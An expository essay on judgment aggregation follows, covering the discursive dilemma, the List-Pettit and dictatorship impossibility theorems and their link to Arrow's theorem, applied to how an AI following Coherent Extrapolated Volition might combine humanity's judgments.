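# The discursive dilemma and the consistency of collective values drawn from many people

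## What is the discursive dilemma, and what has it to do with whose values an AI follows?

The discursive dilemma arises when a group votes separately on connected questions and the majority answers contradict one another, even though each member's own views are consistent. Legal scholars came across the problem in courts with several judges. Since about 2000 it has grown into a field called judgment aggregation, which studies how to combine several people's yes-or-no judgments on connected propositions into one collective set of judgments. The problem also bears on a proposal from AI safety that a very powerful AI should act on the values of all humanity, not only those of the people who build it. Carrying out that proposal requires turning the views of billions of people into something a single system can act on.

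The standard example is a lawsuit. A plaintiff alleges that a defendant broke a contract, and three judges have to decide whether the defendant is liable, that is, owes damages. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if the contract was valid and the defendant breached it. The judges see the matter as follows.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
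| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three judges reason correctly. Judge 1 finds a contract but no breach, and Judge 2 finds the behaviour but no valid contract, so both conclude that the defendant owes nothing. The court can reach a verdict in two ways. It can count the votes on liability alone, which is called the conclusion-based procedure, and the defendant then wins by two votes to one. Or it can count the votes on each of the two issues and apply the law to the results, which is called the premise-based procedure. There are two votes for a valid contract and two for a breach, so the defendant then has to pay.

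The two procedures disagree because different judges make up the two majorities. Judges 1 and 3 find a valid contract, Judges 2 and 3 find a breach, and only Judge 3 finds both. Mongin (2018) observes in *Judgment Aggregation* that the two procedures could never disagree with a single judge, which poses a problem for the old belief that a bench of judges decides more wisely than one.

### From a problem of courts to a problem of logic

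The contract case comes from *The One and the Many*, by the American legal theorists Kornhauser and Sager (1993). In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), they had asked more broadly whether a court's rulings will be coherent as a whole if each judge has a coherent view of the law. They imagined three judges with different doctrines of free speech ruling on bans on misleading advertisements, leaflets in public places and corporate participation in referendum campaigns. The court upholds the advertising ban and strikes down the other two, and all three decisions are by two votes to one. That combination of rulings fits none of the judges' doctrines, and it may not follow from any single set of principles.

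Writers on judgment aggregation often trace the contract case to this 1986 article, as List (2008) does in *Judgment aggregation*. *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory* (Mongin, 2012), which gives the fullest account of the history, dates the paradox later, to an article that Kornhauser published alone in 1992, and says it became central only in the joint article of 1993. Kornhauser and Sager had also studied real cases, but these were too intricate to look strikingly paradoxical, so they used a toy example with simplified contract law.

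Kornhauser and Sager called the clash the doctrinal paradox, after "doctrine", the lawyers' term for the rule that ties the issues to the verdict. A court that counts votes on the verdict respects each judge's deliberation through to the decision he or she would have made alone, while a court that counts votes on the issues can justify its verdict with the kind of reasons the law recognises. Kornhauser and Sager did not think either procedure was always better, and they recommended a "metavote", in which judges who meet the paradox discuss and then vote on how to count.

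In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2001) extends the problem beyond the courtroom. He describes an employee-owned company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. The employees agree to do so if and only if the danger is serious and the protection would work. If three employees hold the same views about danger and effectiveness that the three judges held about contract and breach, the same split results. The pattern also arises when either of two reasons would be enough. In another case, the employees will introduce a system for clocking in and out if it would raise productivity or if it would reassure everyone that the others are doing their share. One employee accepts only the productivity reason, one accepts only the reassurance reason, and the third accepts neither. A majority therefore rejects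 each reason, but a majority still wants the system.

Pettit gave the problem the name now commonly used, the "discursive dilemma". He preferred "discursive" because the problem can arise in any group that tries to base its judgments on reasons, even without a legal doctrine. He preferred "dilemma" to "paradox" because the group must choose between two options that both have drawbacks, which is not strictly a paradox.

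*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a variant of the workplace case with a third condition, that the loss of pay be bearable. Each of the three workers rejects a different condition, so every condition has two votes out of three, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. If the group followed its majorities on the reasons, it would reach a decision that none of its members supports.

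List and Pettit also turned the dilemma into a problem of formal logic. They proved that no rule for deriving a group's judgments from its members' judgments can keep a few attractive features of majority voting and still escape the difficulty. This was the first of a series of impossibility theorems. Condorcet, the French mathematician and philosopher, had taken a similar logical approach in 1785. He analysed his own voting paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, by observing that the propositions with majority support are inconsistent when taken together. In 1952 Guilbaud, another French scholar, began to extend that idea from preferences to opinions of all sorts, though Mongin says that List and Pettit did not know of his work.

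Many authors use "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" interchangeably, but Mongin insists that they are different. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two procedures, one that takes a majority vote on each issue and derives the verdict from the results, and one that takes a majority vote on the verdict itself. It makes sense only where somebody has already sorted the propositions into premises and a conclusion. The discursive dilemma is an inconsistency within one set of majority judgments. Write v for "the contract was valid", b for "the defendant breached it" and d for "the defendant owes damages". A majority accepts each of v, b and not-d, and all three judges accept the legal rule "d if and only if v and b". These four propositions cannot all be true, whichever of them we treat as premises.

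List gives an example that involves no legal rule. A government considers three propositions: that it can afford a deficit, that if it can, it should spend more on education, and that it should spend more on education. One third of its members accept all three, another third accept only the first, and the last third accept only the second. Majorities therefore accept that the government can afford a deficit and that, if it can, it should spend more on education, but a majority rejects spending more.

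Mongin has reservations about the step from the legal problem to List and Pettit's version of it. Their version discards the division between issues and verdict, which gives a legal decision its structure. It also treats the legal rule as one more proposition judges might vote on, when the rule may be a command or a rule of inference and so neither true nor false. This seems a fair complaint about the theory of courts. But no statute lays down which of a population's moral beliefs are reasons and which are conclusions, so for collective values a formulation without that distinction is the safer place to start.

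### Three camps on longer lives

Take an invented example, with no survey behind it. Some population has views on three propositions:

- p: longer lives are good for those who live them.
- q: longer lives are fair to later generations.
- c: an AI should extend lives.

Everyone agrees that c is right if and only if p and q both hold. They otherwise divide into three groups of equal size.

| | p | q | c |
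|---|---|---|---|
| First third | yes | yes | yes |
| Second third | yes | no | no |
| Last third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The second camp thinks longer lives would be a benefit but unfair to the young and the unborn. The last camp thinks they would be neither unfair nor a benefit. Two thirds of the population accept p, two thirds accept q, and two thirds reject c. Any two groups that each contain two thirds of a population must share at least one third of it. Here they share exactly one third, so only a minority accepts both p and q.

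In judgment aggregation, the *agenda* is the list of propositions on which people make judgments, together with their negations. In this example, it contains p, q, c, not-p, not-q and not-c. A *profile* is the list of every member's judgments on the whole agenda. A set of judgments is *consistent* if all the accepted propositions can be true together, given the agreed link between c and the other two in this example. It is *complete* if, for every proposition on the agenda, it contains either that proposition or its negation. List and Pettit leave aside degrees of confidence, so a person who thinks q probable must still accept q, accept not-q or make no judgment.

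Two demands on the collective view now conflict. *Coherence* requires the view to be both consistent and complete. *Responsiveness* requires the collective judgment on each question to follow the members' judgments on that question, with all members counting equally. Majority voting on each proposition is responsive, and it is complete because it gives an answer on p, q and c, but those three answers are inconsistent.

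An AI that had to act on this population's views would face a practical problem. If it followed the votes on p and q, it would set about extending lives against the judgment of two thirds of the people. If it followed the vote on c, it would refrain, but it could give no reason that a majority shares, because the only possible reasons are not-p and not-q, and two thirds reject each of them. The same problem can arise when the questions come up at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that announces in January, after a majority vote, that it will cut taxes, and in June, after another, that it will spend more on defence. In September the members have to decide whether to cut spending elsewhere, and the earlier votes already bear on the answer. A system that acts on people's views over many years would likewise meet new questions while its earlier answers were still in force.

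If values were only preferences, there would be little reason to expect a group's values to be logically consistent. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, distinguish preferences, over which each person has the final say, from judgments, which answer to some standard outside the person who makes them. If two of three friends choosing a restaurant prefer the bistro, the three should go there, and it would be bizarre to overrule them because their reasons do not fit together. But people treat p and q as judgments. Those who disagree about whether longer lives are fair to later generations think that one of them is wrong, and they argue about it. The formal theory does not depend on this distinction. List notes that accepting a proposition could also mean wanting it to be true, although he adopts the usual reading, on which it means believing it.

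### Whose volition, and how much agreement

Some of the opinions that the camps in the example now hold may rest on ignorance or haste, and a powerful AI that acted on them could serve its makers and everyone else badly. Yudkowsky (2004) starts from this problem in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a founding document of AI safety. A man called Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even though he asks for box A.

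A person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want if they were better informed, more reflective and closer to the person they wish to be. In the simple case, the person is only missing a fact. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when there is none in the refrigerator. You bring lemonade because you think the friend would want it if they knew. Other steps go further from what people say they want. Suppose that Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting others, when his real motive is hatred. If Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The extrapolation should also model people who "had grown up farther together", not what each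 would become thinking alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky is wary of where this leads. He grades extrapolations by their distance from the present person, from conclusions the person would readily accept once they were explained to conclusions the person would find incomprehensible. He also warns people against extrapolating one another's views. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter.

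Extrapolation of this kind needs a starting set of people, which Arbital calls the *extrapolation base*. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that it should be all humankind, then some six billion people. He wrote that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. Arbital also favors including everyone now alive, even small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, but it discusses wider bases that add animals or the dead and a narrower one limited to the project's contributors. The proposal is more a first instruction than a plan of government. The AI would work out humanity's extrapolated volition, which could then replace the whole arrangement with something else. Yudkowsky called the proposal unfinished and said he might scrap it within a year. Arbital recommends it for a project's second advanced AI at the earliest, because it is too hard to get right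 on a first attempt.

Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, where those volitions are clear and predictable and there is no strong disagreement. This coherence comes in degrees and is not a simple majority vote, since a firm wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a faint and confused preference of 60 per cent. The AI is to act only where there is enough of it. Coherence in the logical sense defined above is different, because it is a property of a set of judgments and doesn't depend on how many people share them. One person's views can be consistent and complete even if nobody else agrees with them.

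Wide agreement does not guarantee consistency either. Suppose the workers in List and Pettit's example had ten conditions to judge instead of three, and a large population of them was split into ten equal groups, each rejecting a different condition and accepting the other nine. Every condition would have 90 per cent support, but no one would accept the conclusion that the ten conditions jointly require. If the tenth who rejected each condition did not feel strongly about it, there would be considerable coherence, in Yudkowsky's sense, on all ten conditions, and even more on rejecting the conclusion.

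Extrapolation ought to clear up the contradictions in each person's own mind, but the judges in the contract case had none. List and Pettit's theorem assumes that every member's judgments are consistent and complete, which they admit is seldom true of real people. Ideally extrapolated people would come much closer to meeting this condition, and so would resemble the three judges more than ordinary voters do. Their volitions would have strengths, which yes-or-no judgments lack, and they might agree more than people do today, but someone would still have to combine those volitions. An AI that gave up logical coherence would have contradictory aims, or no view on some questions it has to face. Giving up responsiveness would mean setting aside, on some questions, what most people believe even at their best informed, or letting some people count for more than others. Does an extrapolation base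 as broad as humankind have to give up one or the other?

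## Is majority voting to blame, or does every even-handed method fail?

For a single yes-or-no question, majority voting is hard to improve on. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only method that gives a result for every combination of votes, counts all votes equally, treats both answers alike, and never moves against a change of mind but lets one changed vote break a tie. List and Pettit start from May's theorem in a companion paper of 2004 and point out that it covers only a single choice between two options. When a group has to answer several connected questions, majority voting can fail, as it did for the three judges and the three camps. Perhaps the threshold of one half is to blame, and a group could instead require two thirds or three quarters of the votes, or use a more elaborate formula.

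### Four conditions and a short proof

List and Pettit's theorem of 2002 deals with all such methods together. An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that turns a profile into one collective set of judgments. List and Pettit ask four things of it:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile in which each member's judgments are consistent and complete.
- *Collective rationality*: the result is itself always consistent and complete. This is coherence, as defined earlier.
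- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if members exchange their judgments with one another, so nobody counts for more than anyone else.
- *Systematicity*: the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

Systematicity combines independence and neutrality. Independence means that the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on its members' judgments on that proposition. Neutrality means that if the support of certain people is enough for the group to accept p, their support is also enough for it to accept q or not-q.

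The theorem shows that no aggregation rule for two or more people meets all four conditions when the agenda contains p, q, "p and q", and their negations. The life-extension example has such an agenda, with c in place of "p and q".

The proof is short. By systematicity, the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which people accept it, and by anonymity it depends only on how many do. So for a group of a given size there must be a fixed list of winning numbers. If 40 supporters are enough for one proposition, 40 are enough for every other, including the negations. Now take an odd number n of people, at least three, with these judgments:

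| Number of people | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (n − 1)/2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | no | yes | no |
| (n − 3)/2 | no | no | no |

Each person is consistent. The people in the first two rows accept p, and those in the last three accept not-(p and q). Each of these groups has (n + 1)/2 members, and the same number of people accept q. Since the three propositions have equal support, the group must accept all of them or none. If it accepts all of them, it holds that p is true, that q is true and that they are not both true. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept not-p, not-q and "p and q". Both results are inconsistent. When n = 3, the last row is empty and the other rows are the three judges.

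If n is even, let half the people accept p and half reject it. Then p and not-p have equal support, and the group must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete. A coin toss could break this tie, but in a group of six or more, a tie-breaker wouldn't always prevent inconsistency. Let n/2 − 1 people accept both p and q, let two accept only p and two only q, and let the remaining n/2 − 3 accept neither. No question is tied, but p, q and not-(p and q) each have n/2 + 1 supporters, so the group's judgments are again inconsistent.

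This proof does not depend on majority voting, so it also covers other rules. Under the *parity rule*, for example, a group accepts a proposition if an odd number of its members do. The rule is anonymous and systematic, and it always gives an answer when the group has an odd number of members. In the contract case, validity and breach have two supporters each and liability has one, so the court would hold the defendant liable while finding that the contract was invalid and that he had not broken it.

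The theorem also holds for agendas with "p or q" or "if p then q" in place of "p and q", because each is equivalent to the negation of a conjunction. Accepting "p or q" means denying that p and q are both false, and in standard logic, accepting "if p then q" means only denying that p is true and q is false.

### When majority voting is safe

If p and q were the only questions and had no bearing on each other, majority voting would work well. How connected the questions can be before it fails depends on the smallest contradictions on the agenda. A set of propositions is *minimal inconsistent* if its members cannot all be true together, but removing any one of them would make the rest consistent. A proposition and its negation form such a set. Given the agreed link, so do p, q and not-c, since any two of them can be true together. The set of not-p, not-q and c is inconsistent but not minimally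 so, because not-p and c already contradict each other.

With an odd number of voters, majority voting always gives consistent results if and only if no minimal inconsistent set on the agenda has more than two members. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, credits this result to the economists Nehring and Puppe and to his own work with the theorist Franz Dietrich. The "if" direction holds because any two majorities overlap. If the accepted propositions were inconsistent, two of them would contradict each other, and at least one person would have accepted both. That can't happen, because each person's judgments are consistent.

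For the other direction, suppose a minimal inconsistent set has three or more members. We pick three of them and divide the people into three groups, as equal in size as possible. Each group rejects a different one of the three propositions and accepts everything else in the set, which it can do consistently because the set is minimal. Every proposition in the set then has majority support. The examples of the judges and the camps on longer lives are both built this way.

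Some questions of value stay below the limit. Suppose a population votes on whether an AI should help people live to at least 100, to at least 120 and to at least 150. Anyone who accepts a higher figure must accept the lower ones, so all the contradictions are between pairs, such as "at least 120" and "not at least 100". Majority voting therefore gives a consistent result, which matches the view of the person in the middle. But when a conclusion depends on two separate reasons, as c does, the agenda has a minimal inconsistent set of three. Moral questions on which people give reasons will often have this structure.

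### From independence to a dictator

Neutrality is a strong demand. A population might reasonably require more support for "an AI should extend lives" than for "longer lives are good for those who live them". Mongin remarks that systematicity has little in its favour except that many voting rules satisfy it. Later theorists therefore dropped neutrality and kept only independence. They also dropped anonymity and added *unanimity preservation*, a condition that hardly anyone would dispute. It requires that if all members hold exactly the same judgments on the whole agenda, those are the group's judgments.

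What Mongin calls the "canonical theorem" of the field applies to agendas with many logical connections. One proposition *conditionally entails* another if it entails it together with additional propositions on the agenda, provided these are consistent with the first proposition and, separately, with the negation of the second. In the contract case, "the contract was valid" conditionally entails "the defendant owes damages", with the breach and the legal rule as the additional propositions. An agenda is *path-connected* if a chain of conditional entailments leads from every proposition on it to every other.

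The theorem also requires a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when we negate an even number of its members. This condition is easy to satisfy. For example, the set of p, q and not-c becomes consistent when we negate p and q, which gives not-p, not-q and not-c.

On an agenda with both properties, every rule that satisfies universal domain, collective rationality, independence and unanimity preservation is a *dictatorship*, meaning that it always returns the judgments of one particular member. Dokow and Holzman proved this, and also proved that in groups of three or more, any agenda that lacks either property allows a non-dictatorial rule that meets all four conditions. Dietrich and List also proved that the two properties suffice for dictatorship. An earlier version by Nehring and Puppe requires only that the agenda be path-connected, but it also requires the rule to satisfy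 *monotonicity*, which means that extra support for an accepted proposition never makes the group reject it.

List's proof uses winning coalitions. A set of people is a winning coalition for a proposition if the group accepts that proposition whenever those people accept it and everyone else rejects it. Suppose that p conditionally entails q with the help of some propositions Y, and that C is a winning coalition for p. Let the members of C accept p, q and Y, and let everyone else accept Y but reject p and q. The group accepts Y because everyone does, and it accepts p because C does. To stay consistent, it must also accept q, which only the members of C support. So C is a winning coalition for q too. On a path-connected agenda, repeating this reasoning along the chains shows that all propositions have the same winning coalitions. The proof therefore derives neutrality, which the theorists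 had stopped assuming because they considered it too strong.

List next shows, using the condition about even numbers, that a winning coalition still wins when more people join it. The crucial step then repeats the discursive dilemma. Suppose that Judges 1 and 3 are a winning coalition, and so are Judges 2 and 3. In the contract case, the first pair's votes establish that the contract was valid, and the second pair's votes establish that it was breached. Consistency then requires the court to hold the defendant liable, but only Judge 3 believes the defendant is liable. Judge 3 must therefore be a winning coalition alone. In general, the people who belong to both of any two winning coalitions also form a winning coalition.

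Repeatedly intersecting winning coalitions in this way leaves only the people who belong to all of them. These people form a winning coalition themselves, so there must be at least one such person. Everyone else together cannot win, because every winning coalition includes that person. Completeness requires that whenever the group is divided into two parts, one part wins, since otherwise the group would have no answer when the two parts disagreed. So that person wins alone. Under majority voting, Judges 1 and 2 would also be a winning coalition, but they have nobody in common with Judge 3, so majority voting leads to contradiction rather than dictatorship.

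The argument also applies when the "members" are not people. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, apply it to competing ways of making a vague word such as "heap" precise. If every sentence must be either true or false, and the other conditions hold, one of those ways must be the correct one. They also count rival moral theories among the perspectives one might combine. The same theorem would apply to a single person who tried to merge the verdicts of several moral theories question by question.

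The problem also doesn't depend on the words "and" and "if". Dietrich showed that most results in the field hold in any logic with a few basic properties, including logics that have an operator for "it is obligatory that". *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026) uses the same kinds of connection to study agendas of statements about what is possible or necessary.

### Arrow's theorem as a special case

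The best-known impossibility theorem about group decisions is older and concerns preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more options, any rule that combines people's rankings into a collective ranking and satisfies a few mild conditions is a dictatorship. One condition is that if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group. Another, which Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how its members rank those two.

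The canonical theorem yields this result if one treats a ranking as a set of judgments. The agenda consists of propositions such as "x is better than y" and "y is better than z", and a set of them is consistent only if it fits into a ranking without cycles. A person who ranks x first, y second and z third then accepts "x is better than y", "y is better than z" and "x is better than z". Condorcet's cycle, in which x is better than y, y than z and z than x, is a minimal inconsistent set of three. Reversing the first two judgments gives the consistent ranking z, y, x. Dietrich and List, among others, checked that the agenda is also path-connected. Arrow's condition on irrelevant alternatives corresponds to independence and his condition on shared preferences to unanimity preservation, so the only rules left are dictatorships.

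Mongin notes that this derivation covers only strict rankings, in which nobody is indifferent between two options, and that the routes to Arrow's full theorem are roundabout. List and Pettit's own theorem is not a restatement of Arrow's, and neither follows directly from the other. In their 2004 paper they tried the translation in the opposite direction, treating each complete set of judgments as one option in an election. This loses too much information, because a person's judgments then reveal only a favourite option, not how he or she would rank the rest.

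Because of the link with Arrow, the designers of an AI that is to act on the values of many people can't avoid the problem by ignoring moral judgments and collecting only people's rankings of possible futures. If they combined those rankings pair by pair, Arrow's theorem would apply.

### Agendas that escape

The canonical theorem does not apply to several kinds of agenda, though some of the rules that remain possible for them are unattractive. *Judgment aggregation: a survey* (List and Puppe, 2007) reviews the main cases.

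| Agenda | Example | A rule that works |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions only between pairs | minimum ages of 100, 120 and 150 | majority voting |
| Links only through "not" and "if and only if" | p; q; "p if and only if q" | the parity rule |
| A conclusion with a fixed link to its reasons | p; q; c, with the link agreed | unanimity, with "no" as the default |
| Path-connected, with the even-number property | p; q; c; and the link itself | only a dictatorship |

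The parity rule is consistent on the agenda in the second row, but nobody would want to use it, because a single person who started accepting p could make the group stop accepting it.

The last two rows matter more for collective values. Mongin compares them using the contract case. The agenda is not path-connected if the judges take the legal rule as given and vote only on validity, breach and liability, but it becomes path-connected if they also vote on the rule. In the life-extension example, the link is taken as agreed, but a real population would probably dispute it. Some people would say that a benefit to those now living is reason enough, and others would want to add a third condition. Once the disputed link is added to the agenda, only dictatorships satisfy all the conditions of the theorem.

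Dietrich found a more hopeful exception in the meaning of "if". List and Puppe illustrate it with a cabinet that considers whether emissions cause warming, whether the country should cut emissions if they do, and whether it should cut them. In standard logic, a minister who rejects the second proposition must accept that emissions cause warming, because an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. In everyday speech, however, a minister may doubt that emissions cause warming and also deny that warming would be a reason to cut them. This everyday reading makes some combinations of judgments that standard logic forbids consistent, so more voting rules can give consistent results. The cabinet could, for example, decide about cuts by simple majority and accept each of the other two propositions only with three quarters of the votes. This rule satisfies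 independence and counts everyone equally, but it gives up neutrality, because accepting either of those two propositions takes more votes than rejecting it.

### Questions with more than two answers

Many judgments are matters of degree. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, show that expressing judgments as numbers need not leave more room for compromise than a plain yes or no. In their example, a panel of three experts estimates a country's productivity per worker, the number of people in work and its gross domestic product (GDP). By definition, GDP is productivity multiplied by employment.

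| | Productivity (thousand euros per worker) | Employment (million workers) | GDP (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 |

Each expert's estimate of GDP equals their estimate of productivity times their estimate of employment. But the median productivity times the median employment is 2,756 billion euros, while the median estimate of GDP is 2,900 billion. The averages don't match either. Average productivity of 103 thousand euros times average employment of 30 million is 3,090 billion, while the average estimate of GDP is about 3,016 billion.

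Dietrich and List then prove a general theorem with six conditions. Universal domain (which they call universality), collective rationality, anonymity and independence carry over from the yes-or-no case. Independence here means that the collective value of each variable depends only on the individual estimates of that variable. *Pairwise neutrality* applies when a group is split into two camps, each agreed on its own set of estimates. If the first camp's estimates win, those estimates must lose when the two camps swap, so the result depends on the size or make-up of the camps and not on the content of their views. *Reinforcement monotonicity* requires that the collective view stay the same if one more person adopts it. No rule satisfies all six conditions when the variables are linked in groups of three or more, that is, when the problem contains a minimal inconsistent set of at least three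 values.

The median satisfies every condition except collective rationality. The average also violates reinforcement monotonicity. Suppose half the members say 10 and half say 20, so the average is 15. If one member who said 10 switches to 15, the average rises above 15.

This last condition matters more than its wording suggests. The GDP figures clash because they are linked by multiplication. If they were linked by addition, as wages and profits are in total income, the averages would always agree, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In such cases, the theorem rules out averaging only because it requires reinforcement monotonicity, and Dietrich and List themselves ask why one should reject averaging on that ground. They also note that their model covers degrees of belief, desire or approval. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volitions have strengths, so the theorem could apply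 to a system that combined them. If the strengths only had to add up correctly, the system could still average them by giving up reinforcement monotonicity, which is open to doubt.

### The case for and against independence

At least one of the conditions has to be relaxed. Dropping anonymity would defeat the purpose of including all humankind in the extrapolation base. Theorists have also studied groups that stay silent on some questions and groups whose profiles are less varied. Dietrich and List think universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality are hard to abandon, and they regard independence and reinforcement monotonicity as "more contestable". List had already judged in his review that relaxing independence was arguably the most compelling solution.

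Comparing two populations shows why. The first consists of the three camps on longer lives. In the second, one third of the people accept p, q and c, and the other two thirds reject all three. The votes on c are the same in both populations, so independence requires the same collective judgment on c. But each reason for extending lives has majority support in the first population, while most people in the second reject both reasons. Someone who thinks a group should act on its reasons will want to treat the two populations differently, which independence forbids.

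Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation: (Im)possibility theorems*, states the general objection that, under independence, a group can never accept a conclusion because it has accepted the premises. Dietrich and List raise the same doubt about their experts, whose views on productivity and employment seem plainly relevant to GDP. List and colleagues connect the objection with the principle that the truth of a compound sentence depends on the truth of its parts. A group that decides on "p and q" by looking only at the votes on "p and q" ignores the parts.

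The main argument for independence is that it guards against abuse by whoever sets the agenda. Dietrich uses the example of the government whose majorities accepted the deficit and the "if" statement but rejected more spending on education. If the chair puts the deficit and the spending to the vote, the spending will be defeated. If the chair instead puts the deficit and the "if" statement to the vote, the ministers will accept both and so commit themselves to spending more. Had they denied that the country can afford a deficit, this second agenda would have left the spending undecided. The chair can avoid that risk by replacing the "if" statement with the proposition that the country should spend more if and only if it can afford a deficit. The votes on this proposition and the deficit will then settle the spending whatever the ministers decide, and these ministers will settle it in favour.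 Designers who chose the questions on which an AI combined humanity's judgments would have a similar power, even if everyone's judgments counted equally.

Independence gives some protection against this. If the method for deciding each proposition stays fixed, nobody can reverse the answer to a question by adding or removing other questions. A system that has to act for many years would benefit, since new questions could not overturn old answers. But the chair in Dietrich's example removes the question about spending and lets the ministers' other answers settle it, which ordinary independence doesn't prevent. Dietrich therefore defines a stronger condition, which applies independence to every proposition that the answers on the agenda would settle. He proves that a rule with universal domain and collective rationality can satisfy this condition only if it is a dictatorship or returns the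 same judgments whatever people think. This holds for any agenda with two propositions that are not trivially related, even just p and q with no link between them. So no acceptable rule can fully protect against agenda-setters, and the argument for independence has to rest on partial protection.

Independence also helps to stop people from gaining by misreporting their judgments. This is a serious concern in committees, but it seems less pressing for a system that works out people's extrapolated volitions itself, since nobody casts a vote.

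Both arguments are about what could go wrong when someone runs the procedure. They give no reason to believe that a collective judgment on whether to extend lives should ignore what people think about the benefits and fairness of longer lives. As a principle about values, independence looks like the weakest of the conditions. A group that gives it up can still count everyone equally and hold a coherent view, even on a richly connected agenda. But the group would not be fully responsive to its members, because its judgments on some questions would differ from what most of them think about those questions.

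It would also need a way to determine which judgments bear on which. Dietrich proposes to keep independence for a chosen set of premises and derive everything else from them, and he proves that this always gives consistent results if the premises are logically independent of one another. Mongin and Dietrich later found that if the group must also respect unanimous agreement on every proposition, conclusions included, and the premises are connected richly enough through the rest of the agenda, one member dictates the judgments on all the premises. Majority voting on the premises respects unanimous agreement when there are two premises and an agreed link, as in the life-extension example, but with three premises it can override a unanimous conclusion, as in the workplace case with three conditions.

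## Could the group stay silent, or inconsistent, on some questions?

The impossibility theorems assume collective rationality, which requires a group's judgments to be both consistent and complete. A group might escape the theorems by accepting contradictions or by taking no view on some questions. Silence is appealing for a powerful AI, since leaving a matter alone looks cautious when people's values conflict.

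### Does a group need one mind?

A contradiction does little harm as long as nobody reasons from it. In the life-extension example, an AI could hold p, q and not-c and consult only the vote on c whenever longer lives were at issue. But if it also reasoned from p and q, its conduct would depend on which judgment it looked up first. List argues more generally that inconsistent judgments cannot guide action.

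Pettit also has a deeper reason for wanting consistency. Many groups pursue a purpose through a series of decisions, so earlier judgments bear on later ones. If such a group lets each new majority contradict what it has already accepted, outsiders cannot rely on it and its members cannot hold it to anything. Pettit concludes that the group must "collectivize reason", which means keeping its judgments consistent as a whole, as a reasonable person does, even if that requires overruling a majority on some question. In politics, he ties this to the justification of power. As Kornhauser and Sager summarise his view, a community may impose a burden on a dissenting member only if it has committed itself to propositions that support the burden and the member had a proper chance to contest them.

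Kornhauser and Sager reply that a community is not a person and need not reason like one. They imagine a proposal to ease restrictions on abortion. One third of the community opposes the change because they believe abortion takes the life of a person. Another third supports it because they believe the present law violates equality between the sexes, and the last third because they believe the law violates personal autonomy. Neither group of supporters accepts the other's reason, so a majority rejects each reason even though two thirds want the change. In their view, the community has reason enough to change the law because two thirds of its members believe it is unjust. They add that even a single person may be surer that a law is unjust than of any principle explaining why, and may sensibly keep that conviction while looking for the principle.

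Kornhauser and Sager also doubt that anyone could meet Pettit's demand. Suppose a legislature passes three laws. The first is justified only if A is true and B is false, the second only if both are false, and the third only if both are true. Each law might have majority support, but no single view about A and B supports all three. A demand for consistent reasons therefore applies to the whole legislative programme, including laws passed at different times. If the legislature passes the first law this year and the second next year, it is unclear whether it has silently repealed the first by rejecting A. Legislatures have no procedure for settling such questions, and Kornhauser and Sager suspect that imposing one would make them less democratic. Tactical voting is another problem, because it may lead a group to act in ways that make little sense for a single agent but perfect sense given what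 its members are doing.

These are good reasons not to ask of a nation everything we ask of a person. They have less force for an AI, because the system that acts is a single agent even if the people behind it are not. Kornhauser and Sager treat representatives separately from groups that decide for themselves. They say one important test of a representative is how closely his or her choices match those the constituents would make for themselves under some specified conditions. That comes close to describing an AI guided by extrapolated volition. A representative can vote to ease the abortion law without choosing between equality and autonomy, but cannot vote both for and against it. At least for an agent of this kind, their argument supports taking no position on the reasons, which is a form of incompleteness and much easier to defend than contradiction. List also finds the case for consistency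 stronger than the case for completeness.

### How large a majority rules out contradiction?

In favor of completeness, List points out that an agenda often consists of exactly the questions a group has to settle, in which case a missing answer is a failure. Against it, he cites the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who called completeness a "strong and unnatural assumption". Most people have no opinion on many questions, and it is hard to see why a group should always have one.

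A group that may stay silent can require more than a simple majority. Let k be the number of propositions in the largest of the minimal inconsistent sets on its agenda. If the group accepts a proposition only when more than (k − 1)/k of its members accept it, the group's judgments are always consistent.

We can see this by counting the dissenters. If the group accepted k propositions that cannot all be true, fewer than 1/k of the people would reject each one. Even if no one rejected more than one, the dissenters together would make up fewer than k times 1/k of the people, or fewer than everyone. So at least one person would accept all k, which is impossible because each person's judgments are consistent.

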